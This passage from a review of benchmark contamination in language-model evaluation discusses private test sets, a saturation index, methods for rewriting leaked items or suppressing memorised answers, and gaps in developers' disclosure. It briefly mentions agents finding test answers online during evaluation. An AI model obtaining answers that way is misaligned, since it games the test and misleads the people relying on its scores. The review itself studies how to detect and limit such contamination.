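The claim is too strong for the other two types. Keeping HLE private would have prevented the leaks that Han and colleagues found, because agents could not have found its answers online. Keeping PubMedQA private would not have helped, because its source articles are online. Privacy can also limit distributional contamination if the pattern is specific to one test. Exposure to half of MuSR helped with the other half, but developers would find it harder to imitate a test they had never seen.

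Keeping prompts private does not fully prevent direct contamination, because evaluators send the prompts to the companies whose models they test. Angulo and colleagues account for this by also requiring that the test remain isolated.

Preference leakage is hard to place among the five types. A model can gain an advantage by learning the style a judge scores highly, without any information about the test items, their sources or their outcomes. This advantage could count as distributional, but changing the names and numbers in the prompts would not reveal it.

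### Private tests and saturation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) raise a more general objection to private tests in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They studied saturation, the point at which a benchmark can no longer distinguish the best models, in 60 language benchmarks and found no meaningful difference between public and private ones. They advise evaluators not to rely on private test sets alone.

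Their index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. S is 1 if the scores are equal and approaches 0 as they move apart. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7.

Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Because about half of all the benchmarks were saturated, a comparison of the 56 public ones with the four private ones has a margin of error of roughly 50 percentage points. Private tests could saturate much less often than public ones without this study showing it.

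The index also depends heavily on how it treats test size. To stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculate SE as if a test with n items had only √n, so 1,000 items count as about 32. When they used the full number, the benchmarks ranked in a similar order, but only 18.3% stayed in the same saturation category out of five. Their finding that larger tests saturate less follows partly from the formula, because more items mean a smaller SE and a lower index.

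Even with more private tests, the study would not show whether privacy prevents contamination, because a private test can saturate without contamination once several models are good enough to solve nearly all of it. Contamination can also make a test look less saturated. Suppose the top five models all score 85% on a 1,000-item test, so the saturation index is 1. If one model trains on the test and rises to 93%, the index falls to 0.35. The test then seems to separate the models better, but only because one score is inflated.

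Private tests become less useful over time, and evaluators have to replace them with harder ones. Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmarks written by experts stayed useful for longer than others of similar age. Writing items from templates made no significant difference.

### Rewriting leaked items

When a test has already leaked, evaluators can try to repair it. Fang and colleagues did this for four tests in which a model reads long passages and answers a question about them. Their method, LastingBench, has three stages:

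1. Find suspect items. An item counts as leaked if a model answers it correctly without the passages, fails when the question is reworded, or gives the old answer to a question altered to contradict the original.
2. Find the evidence. A reasoning model explains its answer, and a search uses that explanation to pick out the parts of the passages that support it.
3. Change the evidence. A model writes several false versions, for example by moving something from Dubai to Mars, and the method keeps one of them. The correct answer changes accordingly.

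The method changed between 61% and 81% of the items in each test. Most models then scored lower. The largest drop was 30%, for DeepSeek-V3 on HotpotQA, a test built on Wikipedia articles.

These drops are weak evidence of leaked tests. GPT-4o answered 41% of the HotpotQA questions without the passages, but a model trained on Wikipedia would have learned many of the necessary facts even if it had never seen HotpotQA. Rewording is also an unreliable way to detect leaks. It raised Phi-4's score from 63% to 80% on another of the tests.

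A model may also do worse on the rewritten items because it is less likely to give an answer that contradicts what it learned in training. When Fang and colleagues replaced the answers with random alternatives, scores on HotpotQA fell less than with deliberately contradictory ones. Scores therefore seem to depend partly on how strongly a passage contradicts common knowledge, regardless of any leak. Testing a model that had never been trained on HotpotQA would show how much harder the new items are.

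The rewritten tests may still help show whether a model follows the text it is given. But Fang and colleagues published them, so they can leak too. The method also requires passages to rewrite, and most prompts in preference benchmarks don't contain any.

### Correcting the model's answers

Another kind of repair leaves the test unchanged and tries to suppress memorised text by changing how the contaminated model writes its answers. Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*. They fine-tuned a clean version of Llama 2 7B and a contaminated version that also trained on 660 of the 1,319 GSM8K test questions. They then applied several repairs to the contaminated version and compared the results with the clean one.

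Earlier studies had compared only average scores. By that measure, a method called LNE-blocking nearly closed the gap between the two versions, reducing it from 0.319 to 0.024. But errors on individual questions can cancel out in an average. If the clean model solves each of two questions half the time, and the repaired model always solves one and never the other, their averages are identical even though their success rates differ on both questions.

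Hou and colleagues therefore sampled 50 answers to each question and measured the gap question by question:

- gap between averages = |average of (repaired − clean)|
- average gap per question = average of |repaired − clean|

They also grouped the questions by how often the clean model solved them and gave each group equal weight. Otherwise, the many questions that the clean model almost never solves would dominate the result, and a repair method that made the model fail every question would appear to work. By this stricter measure, LNE-blocking reduced the gap only from 0.326 to 0.293.

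Part of that poor result comes from the grouping. When every question counts equally, LNE-blocking halves the gap per question, from 0.379 to 0.188. Someone who needs only an overall score might also be satisfied with a correct average, but the errors may not cancel out for another model. When the contaminated models had trained on paraphrased questions, LNE-blocking made the grouped gap larger than it was with no repair for all three models tested.

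Hou and colleagues propose a method called RailCap. It first records the answer that the contaminated model gives when it always picks the most probable token. Whenever a new answer repeats four tokens in a row from that recording, RailCap lowers the probability of the next recorded token to that of the second most probable token. This makes it easier for the model to depart from the memorised answer. RailCap had the smallest grouped gap in all six of their experiments, but the gap was still 0.191 in the main one.

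A real contaminated model usually has no clean version to compare it with, so nobody can check whether the repair has worked. These methods also cannot repair a reward model that outputs a single score, because they work by changing how a model writes text. New items are probably the better remedy for a leaked preference benchmark.

### Secrecy and outside checks

Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find faulty items. Because SWE-bench Verified is public, *SWE-ABS* could show that many of its tests were too lenient. If the benchmark had been private, only its owners could have discovered this. Similarly, only the owners of a private preference benchmark can check whether the completion marked as chosen is better.

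Secrecy also gives an advantage to whoever holds the prompts. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's blog, points out that Cursor builds, runs and scores CursorBench and does not disclose how many tasks the benchmark contains. In May 2026, Cursor's Composer 2.5 came second on it with 63.2%, behind Claude Opus 4.7 with 64.8%. Cursor evidently did not arrange for its model to win, but it could still have gained a smaller advantage by choosing tasks that resemble the model's training data.

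Evaluators can reduce both problems by publishing retired prompts, or by letting independent reviewers read the test under a confidentiality agreement. Publishing a sample of current prompts would help outsiders sooner, but it would also show developers what to train for.

Readers who cannot see a test depend on what its users disclose. To measure this disclosure, Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders read 41 documents: developers' reports on their own models, benchmark papers and third-party evaluations. For the first capability score in each document, the coders recorded whether the text addressed each of five types of contamination. Of the 38 documents left after three were found unsuitable, none addressed all five, and only 5% fully reported their controls against direct contamination.

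The coders often disagreed. The researchers measured their agreement with a weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more agreement than chance. Across eight questions about the documents, kappa ranged from 0.00 to 0.35, with a median of 0.21. When one coder repeated part of the work, agreement between the two rounds was 0.84.

Kappa can be low even when coders usually agree, if nearly all the answers are the same. Two coders who each independently write "absent" 90% of the time will agree on 82% of documents by chance, and that level of agreement gives a kappa of 0. This explains the low figures for derivative and distributional contamination, which hardly any document mentioned, but not the disagreement about acquired contamination. In ten of 18 disputed cases, the coders could not agree on whether the model had any way to obtain answers during the test.

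The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the lack of disclosure is probably real, since most of the disputed cases would have to change to reverse that conclusion. Coding only the first score may have missed details that a document gave about other tests.

Angulo and colleagues propose a short form to accompany each published score, with an entry for every type of contamination. "Unknown" is a valid answer, because someone testing a closed model often cannot find out what it was trained on. The form would show readers when a control is missing, but they would still have to trust that the entries are true.
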